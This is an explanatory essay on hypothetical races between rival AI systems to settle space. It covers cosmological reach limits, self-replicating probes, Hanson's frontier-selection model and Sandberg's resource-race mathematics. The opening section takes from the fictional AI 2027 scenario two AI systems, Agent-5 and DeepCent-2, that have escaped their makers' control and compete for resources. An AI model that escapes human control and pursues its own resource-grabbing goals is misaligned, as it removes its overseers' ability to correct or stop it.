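# Races between rival AI systems to claim the resources of space

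## What rival AI systems would be racing for

In a hypothetical space race between AI systems, two or more systems with different goals each try to settle stars and galaxies first. The idea draws on estimates of how far, how fast and with how few resources a technological civilisation could spread, and on economic reasoning about resources that nobody owns and anybody can take. Most people who studied these questions had humanity's descendants or aliens in mind, so some of their results need adjusting before they apply to AI systems.

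In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, an invented American company builds Agent-5 and an invented Chinese company builds its rival, DeepCent-2. Both systems are more capable than humans, both have effectively escaped their makers' control, and their goals differ somewhat. Each directs a robot economy that doubles in about a year or less. In the story, they strike a bargain and hand over to a successor they design together. If they instead reached no bargain, and neither could remove the other without losses it was unwilling to accept, both would keep growing and would soon have industry in space, while everything beyond the solar system would still be unclaimed.

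### The reachable universe

The region of space that AI systems could claim is very large but finite. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so nothing launched today, not even light, can reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Everything nearer than that is the reachable universe, which forum writers often call "the lightcone" and the philosopher Toby Ord calls the affectable universe. Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts its radius at 16.5 billion light-years and its contents at roughly 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

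*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) uses round numbers for the available targets: 10¹⁰ stars in our galaxy, 10¹⁵ in a supercluster of galaxies and 10²² in the reachable universe. The first number is low. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) had put the Milky Way at about 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars. The error hardly matters here, because even with the higher figure, the reachable universe has tens of billions of times as many stars as our galaxy.

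Gravity holds each group of galaxies together, but the expansion of space widens the gaps between groups. Ord estimates that about three galaxies move out of reach every year. In some 150 billion years, nothing will be able to leave the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies bound to ours. The yearly loss is only about one part in 5 billion, so a delay of a million years forfeits around 0.02% of the galaxies, and a delay of 100 million years around 2%. Ord concludes that a settler with no competitors has little reason to rush, since a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the settler's spacecraft even one part in 5 billion faster. If Agent-5 is in a hurry, competition from DeepCent-2 is a much more likely reason than the expansion of space.

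How much of space a system can reach depends far more on the speed of its craft than on when they depart. Reachable volume grows with the cube of the distance a craft can cover, so a craft that maintains a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) can reach only a thousandth of the volume that light can. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) applies the same rule to higher speeds and gets about 72% of the volume at 0.9c and 97% at 0.99c. Those percentages are too high for a craft that coasts, because the expansion of space gradually slows it. Armstrong and Sandberg's distances for coasting craft imply about 65% of the volume for a launch at 0.99c, 12% at 0.8c and 2% at 0.5c. Stopping along the way to refuel and accelerate again recovers much of the difference.

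All of this assumes the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes survey results suggesting that dark energy is weakening, and *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) covers the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey that do not quite fit the model either. But *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (Turyshev, 2026) calls the mismatch mild, and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reports that the acceleration continues. Somewhat weaker dark energy would change Ord's numbers but leave his overall picture roughly the same. An end to the acceleration would matter more, because a boundary of this kind exists only in a universe whose expansion accelerates (*Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, 2025). The cosmic deadline would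 then disappear, though each AI system would still have a rival.

### Probes that copy themselves

The standard proposal for reaching 20 billion galaxies is to send self-replicating probes rather than a fleet of colony ships. Each probe would land on an asteroid or planet, build an industry from local material and then make copies of itself. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a craft a "seed". Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a much larger factory that makes acorns.

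The paper distinguishes the replicator, which is the part that must arrive, from the whole probe, which also carries the means of stopping. Its main case is a replicator of 30 grams, including the AI and manipulator arms. Its upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a cautious 1980 design. The rest of the paper depends on two assumptions, that engineers will eventually be able to do anything nature already does and that machines will be able to do any task without human labour. These are bold assumptions for a paper about humans and aliens, but two superhuman AI systems that already run automated industries would nearly satisfy the second from the start.

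How hard it is to deliver a replicator depends mostly on its speed. The kinetic energy of a fast object is (γ − 1)mc², where m is its mass and γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1/√(1 − v²/c²) for an object moving at speed v. Three values are enough to show the pattern:

- At 0.5c, γ is 1.15, and the energy is 0.15 times mc².
- At 0.8c, γ is 1.67, and the energy is 0.67 times mc².
- At 0.99c, γ is 7.1, and the energy is 6.1 times mc².

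Increasing speed from 0.8c to 0.99c cuts the travel time by about a fifth but takes nine times the energy. The energy needed for each further cut in travel time grows without limit as speed approaches that of light.

Stopping a probe is harder than launching it. A fixed launcher at home, such as a long row of electromagnetic coils, can supply the initial push, so the probe need not carry fuel for it, but the destination has no such machine. A probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry braking fuel, plus more fuel to slow that fuel, and so on. For a probe travelling at speed v, the relativistic rocket equation gives a ratio of launch mass to final mass of exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)], where c is the speed of light and u is the speed of the exhaust. This ratio grows without limit as v nears c, and halving the exhaust speed squares it.

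According to Sandberg, even a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into a beam of light, must start braking with 3.7 times its final mass at γ = 2, 5.8 times at γ = 3 and 19.9 times at γ = 10. Realistic engines need far more fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that stopping a 30-gram replicator with nuclear fusion takes a probe of 20 kilograms at 0.5c, 13.6 tonnes at 0.8c and more than a billion tonnes at 0.99c. The launcher has to accelerate all of that mass.

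### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg considered what it would take to launch such probes at every galaxy in range. In their plan, the power comes from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built by dismantling Mercury. The project begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They assume that a tenth of the energy collected goes into throwing material off the planet, that half of the planet's material is usable, and that each batch takes five years to become working collectors. Each batch provides the power to mine a larger one. On these figures, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the mass comes off in the last four.

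Launching the probes is quick if a completed Dyson swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and the launchers are 50% efficient. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out three versions, each with a different engine for slowing the probes. To allow for losses to dust, they assumed two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at 99% of the speed of light.

| Braking engine | Launch speed | Probe mass with 30 g replicator | Galaxies in range | Probes sent | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
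|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5c | 35 t | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 0.8c | 15 t | 762 million | 1.52 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 0.99c | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title are the launch time for the fusion version, which takes the longest of the three to launch. It reaches less than a fifth as many galaxies as the antimatter version. The counts here are lower than Ord's because they include only bright galaxies. Each probe flies straight to its target galaxy, builds a new swarm there and fires a second wave at the stars around it, so two or three generations of probes would be enough to reach nearly every star.

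Armstrong and Sandberg name two weak points in their analysis, the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. Their probes fly without shields, and if large dust grains were ten times as common as they assumed, getting beyond the Local Group would become problematic. Rocket efficiency matters most for heavy payloads. Sandberg told Muehlhauser, in *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, that with the 500-tonne replicator, a fusion engine 45% less efficient than planned would stretch the launch to a billion years. There are ways around both problems. A magnetic sail, which brakes by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas of the target galaxy, might stop a probe from 0.99c in about two centuries without using fuel. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* assumes a much heavier craft, with 10 to 50 tonnes of shielding and other equipment for each tonne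 of payload, and 100 to 1,000 probes per galaxy. The total energy required is still only about 0.1% of the Sun's output over a few thousand years.

The finding that one solar system has more than enough energy for the job seems fairly reliable, but the six-hour estimate is much less so. The difference between six hours and 11,400 years would matter little to a single civilisation, but for Agent-5 it could determine whether it or a rival gets the nearer stars.

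The calculation also assumes that one party controls the Sun, but Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would both want Mercury and the same sunlight. Even so, a system that held 1% of the finished swarm could carry out the whole fusion launch in 25 days. A large industrial lead therefore would not by itself stop a weaker rival from sending probes everywhere, though those probes might not be the first to arrive.

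### Why arriving first matters

The cosmic commons are the resources in space that nobody owns and that go to whoever arrives first. A latecomer with a better claim can sometimes appeal to a court on Earth, but there may be no court between the stars, and distance would make one slow to act. Alpha Centauri is about four light-years away, so sending a question there and getting an answer takes about eight years. The same exchange with the edge of the galaxy, some 25,000 light-years away, takes about 50,000 years. Ord estimates that a probe that travels more than about 8 billion light-years can never get a message home, because space expands too much in the meantime. Agent-5 therefore has to build its probes' instructions into them before launch.

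Delay also hides rivals from each other. If DeepCent-2 fires a probe at Alpha Centauri at 0.8c, the trip takes five years and the light from the launch takes four, so an occupant there has one year to prepare. At 0.99c, the occupant has about two weeks.

The first probe to arrive has time to establish itself before its rivals. If a replicator needs roughly three decades to turn a planet into a solar swarm, as in the Mercury calculation, then a second probe landing thirty years later would face an industry that runs on much of a star's output. Sandberg's model goes further and assumes that every claimed site is safe from attack. He argues that an occupant able to convert matter into energy could burn up the site's resources before giving them up, leaving an invader who wanted them with a loss. This assumption is contestable, but it explains why so much of this literature focuses on arrival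 times.

A settler alone in the universe should delay launching for as long as better engines are worth the wait. If there are competitors, though, whoever stays home to do research may find the surrounding space already taken by somebody with other values, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *To reduce astronomical waste*. Armstrong and Sandberg make a similar argument about alien civilisations. Each might be content to leave the universe empty, but fears that another will seize galaxies and use them against it. Since probes take few resources to launch, the safe course for each is to go first. This reasoning only partly fits two AI systems in the same solar system. Each knows it has a competitor, which strengthens the case for going first, but unlike aliens in separate galaxies, the two can talk before they launch.

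In a race for sites, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would each try to reach unclaimed stars before the other does. This does not imply that they would ruin the universe in the process or fight an interstellar war. If a launch uses a few hours of sunlight, they could race for every galaxy in range and leave nearly all of the resources they were competing for intact.

Rival AI systems waste resources when they try to beat each other with resources they could have used for something else. Suppose two systems aim for the same star, and each keeps adding fuel to arrive a little earlier. One of them still gets the star, and the extra fuel gains the two nothing overall. Hanson calls this kind of waste "burning the cosmic commons", and he expects competition that selects for the fastest settlers to favour it.

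Whether AI systems would fight over sites already taken depends on different facts, chiefly how many resources it takes to attack a site compared with defending it. A race could end in permanent peace if settled star systems were easy to defend. Two AI systems that had divided the galaxies by agreement instead of racing for them could still go to war over the border a billion years later.

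## Hanson's model: how competition selects the fastest settlers

Hanson's case that a race would burn the cosmic commons depends on a selection effect. If settlers spread outward for a very long time, and some spread slightly faster than others, the faster ones will end up at the frontier, whatever anybody at home intended. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, used this effect to work out frontier settlers' behavior without knowing anything about their biology, culture or original goals. One of his aims was to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien activity. He did not discuss rival AI systems, so his results apply to Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 only as far as his premises do.

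### The premises

In the model, each self-replicating probe founds a colony at a site such as a star, and the colony launches the next generation. Hanson makes five main assumptions:

- Settlers differ in what they value, or their values can change from one generation to the next.
- Each colony is free to act on its own values.
- Nobody enforces ownership of empty sites, so a site goes to whichever probe lands first.
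- Technology has stopped improving, and every colony has the same technology.
- Expansion has gone on for many generations without meeting settlers from elsewhere, which gives selection time to determine who is at the frontier.

Hanson bases the assumption about ownership on the speed limit, since nobody could easily catch a fast probe to enforce a rule. He considers fixed technology plausible in the long run, once the laws of physics are well known and engineers have explored most possible designs. To keep the mathematics manageable, he also assumes that sites are all alike and evenly spread, that probes fly much further than the distance between neighbouring sites, and that a probe that finds its target occupied is too weak to try another.

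Under the first assumption, settlers' preferences vary. This variation matters at the start of the process, but selection then removes most of it from the frontier. Hanson's equations give all settlers the same preferences because they describe the settlers who remain.

### The frontier condition

A frontier colony must decide when to launch probes and how far to send them. Launching early saves time, but a young colony has little industry and can build few probes. Sending probes farther covers more distance per hop, but dust and breakdowns destroy more of them on the way.

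Let s be the number of years a colony stays at a site before launching, x the distance its probes fly and v their speed. The time from one landing to the next is then

T = s + x/v

where s includes the time a probe needs to brake. If the colony can launch N(s) probes after s years, and A(x) probes must set out for one to survive a flight of length x, the average number of surviving descendants is

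G = N(s) / A(x).

The frontier advances by x every T years, so the winning strategy maximizes x/T while keeping G at least 1. Hanson also lets colonies choose how fast and how tough to make their probes. Faster or tougher probes take more resources, so a colony can launch fewer of them.

G must be at least 1, because a lineage that leaves fewer than one survivor per colony dies out. Hanson's less obvious result is that G must equal 1 at a stable frontier. Suppose that each frontier colony left two survivors on average. After 20 generations, a single colony would have about a million descendants at the frontier. Some of these could launch a little earlier or aim a little further, lose more probes as a result, and still leave more than one survivor each. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This can happen whenever G is above 1.

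So on average one probe per colony survives, whether the colony launches ten or ten trillion. Similarly, plants in a stable population may scatter thousands of seeds for each one that grows up to scatter its own. The result applies only at the very front. Further back, colonies leave more than one descendant each, and the territory fills up.

A colony that stayed 1% longer and aimed its probes 1% further would advance at the same speed, apart from any change in its losses. Under the best strategy, the additional probes from the longer stay exactly make up for the additional losses on the longer flight.

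### An illustrative example

Hanson leaves his growth and loss functions general, so the numbers here are invented, only to show how the condition works. Suppose a colony can launch (s/10)¹⁰ probes after s years, or one probe after ten years and about a thousand after twenty. The probes fly at 0.9c, and the number still working falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10 light-years.

For one probe to survive, the hop length x must be 100 × ln(s/10) light-years, where s is the length of the stay in years. The frontier takes s/x + 1/0.9 years to advance one light-year, and this time is shortest when ln(s/10) = 1, which gives a stay of about 27 years and a hop of 100 light-years. The colony launches about 22,000 probes and loses all but one. A full cycle takes 138 years, so the frontier moves at about 0.723c, compared with 0.9c for the probes.

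The table compares this colony with two others, each of which chooses its best strategy under different conditions.

| Strategy | Stay | Hop | Probes launched | Frontier speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All resources go into probes | 27.2 years | 100 light-years | 22,000 | 0.723c |
| Half the resources go to something else | 29.1 years | 100 light-years | 22,000 | 0.713c |
| All resources go into probes with half the loss rate, at no extra cost | 27.2 years | 200 light-years | 22,000 | 0.802c |

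A colony that uses half its resources for something else, such as computation, does best to stay two years longer and then launch the same number of probes. Its industry doubles roughly every two years at that stage, so it needs one more doubling to make up for the half it diverted. This lowers the frontier speed by only 1.4%, but these settlers keep falling further behind the leaders. By the time the leaders have covered 10,000 light-years, the slower settlers are roughly 140 light-years behind and will need almost 200 years to reach the same point.

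The size of the penalty depends on the invented numbers. If the number of launchable probes grew as (s/10)⁵ instead, the same diversion would reduce the speed by nearly 5%. In either case, settlers who put everything into expansion eventually hold the frontier, provided that some exist and the race lasts long enough.

### Tough probes and late launches

Hanson calls a probe's ability to survive the flight its "hardness", which is very valuable in his model. Doubling a probe's hardness halves its chance of being lost per light-year and reduces the number of probes needed for one survivor to its square root. A trillion plain probes are then equivalent to a million that are twice as hard, or a thousand that are four times as hard. In the example, 148 probes that are twice as hard could replace 22,000 plain ones over the same distance. A colony could therefore use up to 148 times the resources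 on each probe without using more overall.

Greater hardness justifies a much smaller increase in resources per probe when few probes are lost. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for forty probes per galaxy at 0.99c. If forty is right, doubling the hardness would justify only about a sixfold increase.

Assuming a constant risk of loss per light-year, Hanson also finds that frontier settlers should wait to launch until growth at their site has begun to slow. While growth is still speeding up, an extra year of building adds more to the distance the probes can cover than the delay takes away. In the example, industry grows 100% a year in year 10 and 37% a year at launch. The colony usually sends nearly everything at once when it launches.

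If humanity's descendants followed this rule, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has sped up over history, began to slow. By the same logic, Agent-5 would keep building at home for as long as its robot economy doubled every year. But the rule describes a settler with no rivals nearby, and Agent-5 has a nearby rival in DeepCent-2.

### What the frontier burns

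"Burning the Cosmic Commons" predicts that frontier settlers use up the resources that support fast growth and leave most of those that support only slow growth. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash and leaves the thick tree trunks mostly untouched. Readers often take the title to mean that settlers consume everything in their path. Hanson may have encouraged this reading when he announced the paper, because he predicted "large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds" ("oasis" is his word for a site).

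Hanson corrected the misreading in a mailing-list message, *Burning Cosmic Commons* (1999). He explained that most of the material behind the frontier is still there, but it does not help anyone get ahead. If probes could grow faster on comets than on asteroids, a passing wave of them might leave a system with plenty of asteroids and few comets. Large projects such as capturing most of a star's light could take too long to be worthwhile, in which case most stars would go on shining into empty space.

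Whether the fastest settlers would use starlight or leave it behind depends on how quickly they can collect it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years, close to the 27-year stay in the invented example. If frontier colonies stayed that long anyway, they might well build solar swarms, but if the best stay were five years, they would probably take the easiest asteroids and leave.

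The model also predicts that settlers who fall behind will keep trying to catch up, because they inherit the preferences that kept their ancestors at the frontier. Some fall behind because chance delays their colony, and others because they remain at a site after its main launch. If the launch has reduced growth at their site, they do best to leave as soon as possible. They might pass through a region of space and leave very little behind, which is how Hanson reconciles an old wave of alien settlers with a sky that looks empty.

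This part of the argument drew the most resistance. In the mailing-list thread *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, David Blenkinsop (2000) quoted Hanson's comparison of these settlers to people trapped in a submarine on the seabed, whom evolution has disposed to try to escape even when their situation looks hopeless. Blenkinsop replied that staying put is fatal in a submarine but perfectly safe at a star, and he doubted that selection could remove every settler inclined to stay.

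Hanson (2000), in the same thread, conceded that settlers probably fill every niche eventually, but asked how long that would take. Selection first has to produce settlers who keep moving, and some of their descendants then have to differ enough to stop. He guessed that most of the settlers who stopped would come from slower waves from the same home, rather than from the leaders' descendants.

Blenkinsop seems right that the model needs another assumption to keep the interior empty. Selection at the frontier favours settlers who keep moving while they have a chance of leading. It has little effect on what a colony does once that chance is almost gone.

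### The rapacious hardscrapple frontier

Hanson's essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) applies the model to humanity's descendants a million years from now and gives this last point much more weight. Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of those descendants. "Hardscrapple" refers to a hard life without luxuries, and "rapacious" to settlers who take what they need for growth and ignore what happens to the site afterwards.

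Colonies at the frontier devote almost no resources to luxuries when those resources could speed up growth or travel, though Hanson thinks their inhabitants could still find their lives worthwhile. They accept very high losses as long as the risks to different probes are independent, because such losses average out along a wide frontier. Settlers who have fallen somewhat behind take bigger gambles, because only an unlikely success can return them to the front.

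The essay adjusts the 1998 picture in several ways. Each generation has a larger area to cover as the frontier expands in a sphere, so more than one probe per colony must survive and the frontier has to slow down a little. It slows further between galaxies, where there are fewer places to stop. Colonies at a galaxy's edge would build up reserves before crossing, and dwarf galaxies would be valuable stopping places. Groups of settlers might also cooperate along their shared path to keep outsiders away and avoid sending two probes to the same site.

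Hanson also explains how competition could start despite efforts to prevent it. While the economy around Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun settlers who break the rules. As growth slows, the home system loses that advantage. Once enough settlers with varied goals are far enough away and moving fast enough, threats and rewards from home can't reach them in time to affect what they do.

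The model's prediction about the interior changes if a few settlers stay behind. Settlers can remain competitive at the frontier for a long time even if they occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources at sites already far behind it. A few settlers who stay at such a site and stop chasing the leaders can develop it, hold it against latecomers and send probes to deserted neighbours. Even if this happens at only a few sites, nearly all the others nearby fill up soon afterwards. The region behind the frontier then becomes "lively and full" instead of dead and empty.

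Who ends up living behind the frontier depends on which settlers led it when it passed and how often they left behind someone willing to stay. Selection works only weakly against leaving anyone behind, so Hanson expects the habits of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary. For an AI system, these habits need not be arbitrary, because its designer or the system itself could program every probe before launch to settle down eventually. Most of the territory would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so that instruction could matter more than anything the leading colonies do, provided it survived all the copying between launch and settlement.

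### What the model leaves out

Hanson lists several gaps in the 1998 paper. He does not model coordination between colonies, or what happens when waves from different origins collide. The model treats space as uniform, which ignores the clumping of dust around galaxies. He also says the first stages of expansion need more work, because technology is still changing then and settlers may be less willing to gamble.

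Hanson thinks his model's most serious omission may be slower waves of settlers with different preferences, which could live on whatever the first wave found too slow to use. He argues that later waves can safely be ignored if they are much slower than 79% of the first wave's speed, since the volume covered grows with the cube of speed and 0.79 cubed is about a half.

But a second wave can be much faster than that. In the worked example, settlers who divert half their resources travel at nearly 99% of the leaders' speed, so at any moment they have covered about 96% as much volume. They never lead, and the leaders have already taken the best sites. Yet if the leaders move on and leave the slow resources untouched, these second-wave settlers could end up with most of the territory. The 1998 paper deals mainly with who wins the frontier rather than who owns the territory afterwards.

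### Would the premises hold for AI systems?

Exact copying most affects the model's assumption that settlers vary. If every probe from Agent-5 carries the same goals, there are no differences in goals for selection to act on inside Agent-5's territory. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a forum post that extends Hanson's argument to civilisations and AI systems, separates selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. If a civilisation fixes its values early, only selection between civilisations remains, which according to the post would probably be much weaker. With Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, selection would act on only two candidates. The faster one would lead, but it might still use a large share of its resources for purposes other than expansion.

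This protection requires almost perfect copying. Suppose every frontier colony in the worked example diverts half its resources, until one stops. If that colony keeps to the others' timetable, it can launch twice as many probes, so it leaves two survivors per generation instead of one. Within 20 generations, or 2,000 light-years, it has about a million descendants.

Computers can compare spare copies and correct errors, which should make accidental changes extremely rare. Deliberate changes are harder to rule out, because a colony might redesign its successors for local conditions and alter their goals by mistake. An AI system could forbid all redesign, but then its probes might cope badly with anything the system had not foreseen.

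Exact copying also helps selection by keeping strategies stable. In his 2008 essay, Hanson says the evolutionary approach needs stable personalities as well as variation and many generations, because a fast strategy cannot spread if the next generation abandons it. AI systems could be far more stable than human settlers. Hanson adds that one or two competitors determined to win at any cost may be enough, given enough generations. If DeepCent-2 were a locust, valuing only further expansion, exact copying would preserve that goal in its copies. It is less clear whether Agent-5 would then fall behind, since a system with other goals could also expand first and pursue them later.

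Distance would make the colonies of AI systems physically autonomous, but this would matter little if they would all make the same choice anyway. In the 2000 thread, Hal Finney asked whether engineered settlers could "lock in" certain principles in their daughter colonies to avoid a wasteful race. Hanson answered that intelligence and foresight are not enough, because the difficulty lies in coordinating and keeping commitments. He compared settlers to firms that would all gain from fixing prices but are each tempted to undercut the others. He agreed that a single agency could assign sites and take its time, but said that if anyone else got ahead of it, its police would always arrive too late.

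A single AI system may be able to solve this problem by copying itself exactly, since its colonies would have no private interests to pursue. With two systems, each could bind its own colonies but not its rival's, so Hanson's price-fixing problem would remain, with two competitors instead of thousands.

The lack of enforced ownership also carries over only in part. Agent-5 could allocate sites among its own probes, and identical copies would have no reason to steal from each other. Only sites that DeepCent-2 might also reach would still go to whoever arrived first. Wei Dai similarly suggested in 1998 that coordinated regions might face pressure for speed only at their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, but said that somebody would have to build a model to find out. Dai's suggestion seems more plausible for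 two AI systems than for the many independent colonies Hanson had in mind, but the border could be very long if both systems sent probes in every direction.

The assumption that technology is fixed is doubtful at the start of a race and more plausible later. Hanson's essay allows a million years for technological progress to end. Superhuman AI systems might reach that point much sooner, but Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could still launch their first probes with different engines. The system with the better engine might then lead, whatever its goals. Selection favours the settlers who put the most into expansion only when they are otherwise evenly matched.

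Hanson's model assumes many generations of settlers, which may be its weakest assumption for AI systems. With the example's 100-light-year hops, crossing the Milky Way takes about a thousand generations, long enough for settlers who divert half their resources to fall some 1,400 light-years behind. Hanson's essay assumes that no probe can quickly and reliably cover a million light-years in one voyage. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes are meant to travel much further than that without stopping, and Sandberg notes that such long hops leave few generations for competition to act on. The amount of dust between galaxies may determine which assumption is closer to the truth. If settling a distant galaxy took three generations, and diverting half the resources still delayed settlers by two years in each, the slower settlers would arrive only six years late.

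## Two rivals starting from the same place

In Hanson's model, selection takes many generations to bring the fastest settlers to the front. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would launch from the same solar system, but one would have more industry from the start. Sandberg's *Space races* analyses this kind of race between two groups within one species. Its mathematics uses only the groups' resources, probes and launch dates, so it applies to two AI systems with little change. Its main result is that if each group can see the other's plans, the richer one can reach every target first, however small its advantage.

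### How resources become speed

Suppose a group has resources with a total mass R and turns a fraction f of them into probes. It converts the rest into energy, without any loss, and uses that energy to accelerate the probes. The energy available is (1 − f)Rc², and accelerating the probes to a Lorentz factor of γ takes (γ − 1)fRc². Setting these equal gives

γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²).

γ is the group's total resources divided by the total mass of its probes, so a group doubles its γ if it halves the number of probes it sends without changing the mass of each.

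The table combines this speed formula with the braking fuel each probe needs, for a perfect rocket and for a fusion rocket with an exhaust speed of 0.119c.

| Resources made into probes | γ | Speed | Probe mass per kg of payload, perfect rocket | Probe mass per kg of payload, fusion rocket | Resources that arrive as payload, perfect rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.6c | 2 kg | 340 kg | 40% |
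| 50% | 2 | 0.87c | 3.7 kg | 64 t | 13% |
| 33% | 3 | 0.94c | 5.8 kg | 2,700 t | 6% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.995c | 19.9 kg | 84 million t | 0.5% |

Perfect conversion of matter into energy is a generous assumption. Hydrogen fusion releases only about 0.7% of the fuel's mass as energy, so a group that relied on it would have to burn 99% of its resources to accelerate the other 1% to 0.8c. A system with a solar swarm would avoid this problem because its energy would come from the Sun rather than its own matter.

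Sandberg also considers a group that wants to settle a whole sphere of space as early as possible. Its best plan is to have every probe arrive at the same time, with the fastest ones going to the edge. He calculates that the outermost probes can approach the speed of light only if the group turns no more than 27% of its resources into probes. The limit should be 42%, because the average Lorentz factor γ is 3π/4, or about 2.36, when destinations are spread evenly through the sphere. Fast expansion on this scale is therefore somewhat easier than he suggests.

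### Dust, gas and top speed

Sandberg assumes that a dust grain destroys a probe if it hits with enough energy to break all the probe's chemical bonds, about 66 million joules per kilogram for diamond. Heavier probes can therefore fly faster. If the largest grain on the route weighs 2.5 micrograms, a bare 30-gram probe is safe only up to 0.13c, while a 3.4-kilogram probe is safe up to 0.87c. Fast probes are already heavy because they carry braking fuel, so Sandberg expects braking to limit most designs before dust does.

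Smaller grains wear a probe down. According to *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017), dust would remove about 5 kilograms of shielding per square metre on a six-light-year flight at 0.1c. The shielding needed adds weight but need not rule out the trip. Hoang (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, found that at 0.2c, gas could damage quartz to a depth of about 0.1 millimetres on the way to Alpha Centauri, and dust could erode about half a millimetre over part of such a route. These results are of limited use for the speeds in Sandberg's race, because each grain hits with nearly fifty times as much energy at 0.87c as at 0.2c.

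A group can also send spare probes to cover losses, but the number it needs grows exponentially with the danger. Sandberg concludes that a route is usually either safe enough for a few probes or so dangerous that only huge numbers of very cheap ones would work.

Gas sets another limit, because it strikes a fast probe like a beam of protons. At γ = 2, the beam delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre, over thirty times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12, though a thin rod flying end-on could get to γ = 96 before it did. *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight* (Yurtsever and Wilkinson, 2015) points out that even without dust or gas, collisions with the faint radiation left over from the early universe would limit a craft to slightly below the speed of light. Sandberg estimates that this matters only at γ around 100 million.

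The exact speed limit makes little difference to travel times. A probe at γ = 10 takes only about 500 years longer than light to cross 100,000 light-years, so two rivals that can both fly that fast can't go much faster.

### Why the richer system can take everything

When probes travel below top speed, a small advantage in resources is enough to win every target. Suppose DeepCent-2 turns half its resources into probes and launches them at γ = 2, or 0.866c. Agent-5, with 10% more resources, sends identical probes to the same targets and puts its whole surplus into launch energy, which gives γ = 2.2, or 0.891c. At a star 100,000 light-years away, Agent-5's probe arrives about 3,200 years before its rival's.

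Agent-5 could watch DeepCent-2's probe leave, wait 3,000 years and still overtake it. To reach distant targets first, DeepCent-2 would therefore have to keep its plans secret for a very long time.

The advantage is much smaller at nearby stars. Agent-5 would reach Alpha Centauri only seven weeks before its rival. If a replicator needs three decades to build a solar swarm, Agent-5 would finish one before its rival arrived only at stars more than about 940 light-years away. A seven-week lead is enough to claim a system if, as Sandberg assumes, claimed sites are safe from attack. If they aren't, two probes that landed only weeks apart might each end up with part of the system, so his result is more convincing for distant stars than for nearby ones.

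A system with faster probes would also have the most distant galaxies to itself, unless its rival's probes stopped to refuel.

### Secret plans

The poorer system's best response is to send fewer but faster probes. If DeepCent-2 had a tenth of Agent-5's resources but aimed at a twentieth as many targets, its probes would have twice the γ and would win those targets. Agent-5 could still win them by moving resources there and leaving other targets for later, but only if it knew which ones DeepCent-2 had chosen. Sandberg notes that hidden information and random choices would therefore matter, but does not calculate how much.

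A standard model for this kind of contest is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide limited resources among several prizes and whoever commits more to a prize wins it. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, review the model for engineers who protect computer networks and similar systems. In a version where players must stay within budget only on average, a weaker player with resources X, facing a stronger one with Y, can expect a share of X/(2Y) if both choose in secret. This is also a good approximation with strict budgets when there are about ten or more prizes.

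The weaker player gets this share by giving up most of the prizes. With a tenth of its rival's resources, it picks a tenth of the prizes at random, commits as much to each as its rival does on average, and wins half of those it competes for. DeepCent-2 would then get about 5% of the targets. If it had to commit all its resources publicly before Agent-5 chose, it would get nothing, which matches Sandberg's result.

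Launches might be hard to hide. Accelerating one 15-tonne fusion probe to 0.8c takes about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, more than humanity now uses in a year, and Agent-5 would be watching from the same solar system. DeepCent-2 could more easily hide a probe's exact target, because a probe on its way to another galaxy could choose its star late in the flight. Until then, Agent-5 might know only which galaxy the probe was heading for.

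### When both reach top speed

Once both systems' probes fly as fast as dust and heat allow, Agent-5 can use its extra resources to send more probes than DeepCent-2, but not faster ones. Sandberg compares these launches to lottery tickets. Both systems could launch probes that will probably fail, on the chance that their own survives and the rival's is lost. The richer system could send probes to the safe targets, with plenty of spares, and leave its rival to gamble on the dangerous ones.

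Sandberg gives the poorer group's chance of winning such a gamble as R₁/R₂, where R₁ is its own resources and R₂ its rival's, but that ratio is the odds. The probability is R₁/(R₁ + R₂), which is also the rule for lottery contests in Paarporn and Marden's review. Under this rule, DeepCent-2 would win about 9% of the targets with a tenth of Agent-5's resources, nearly twice its share in the secret contest below top speed.

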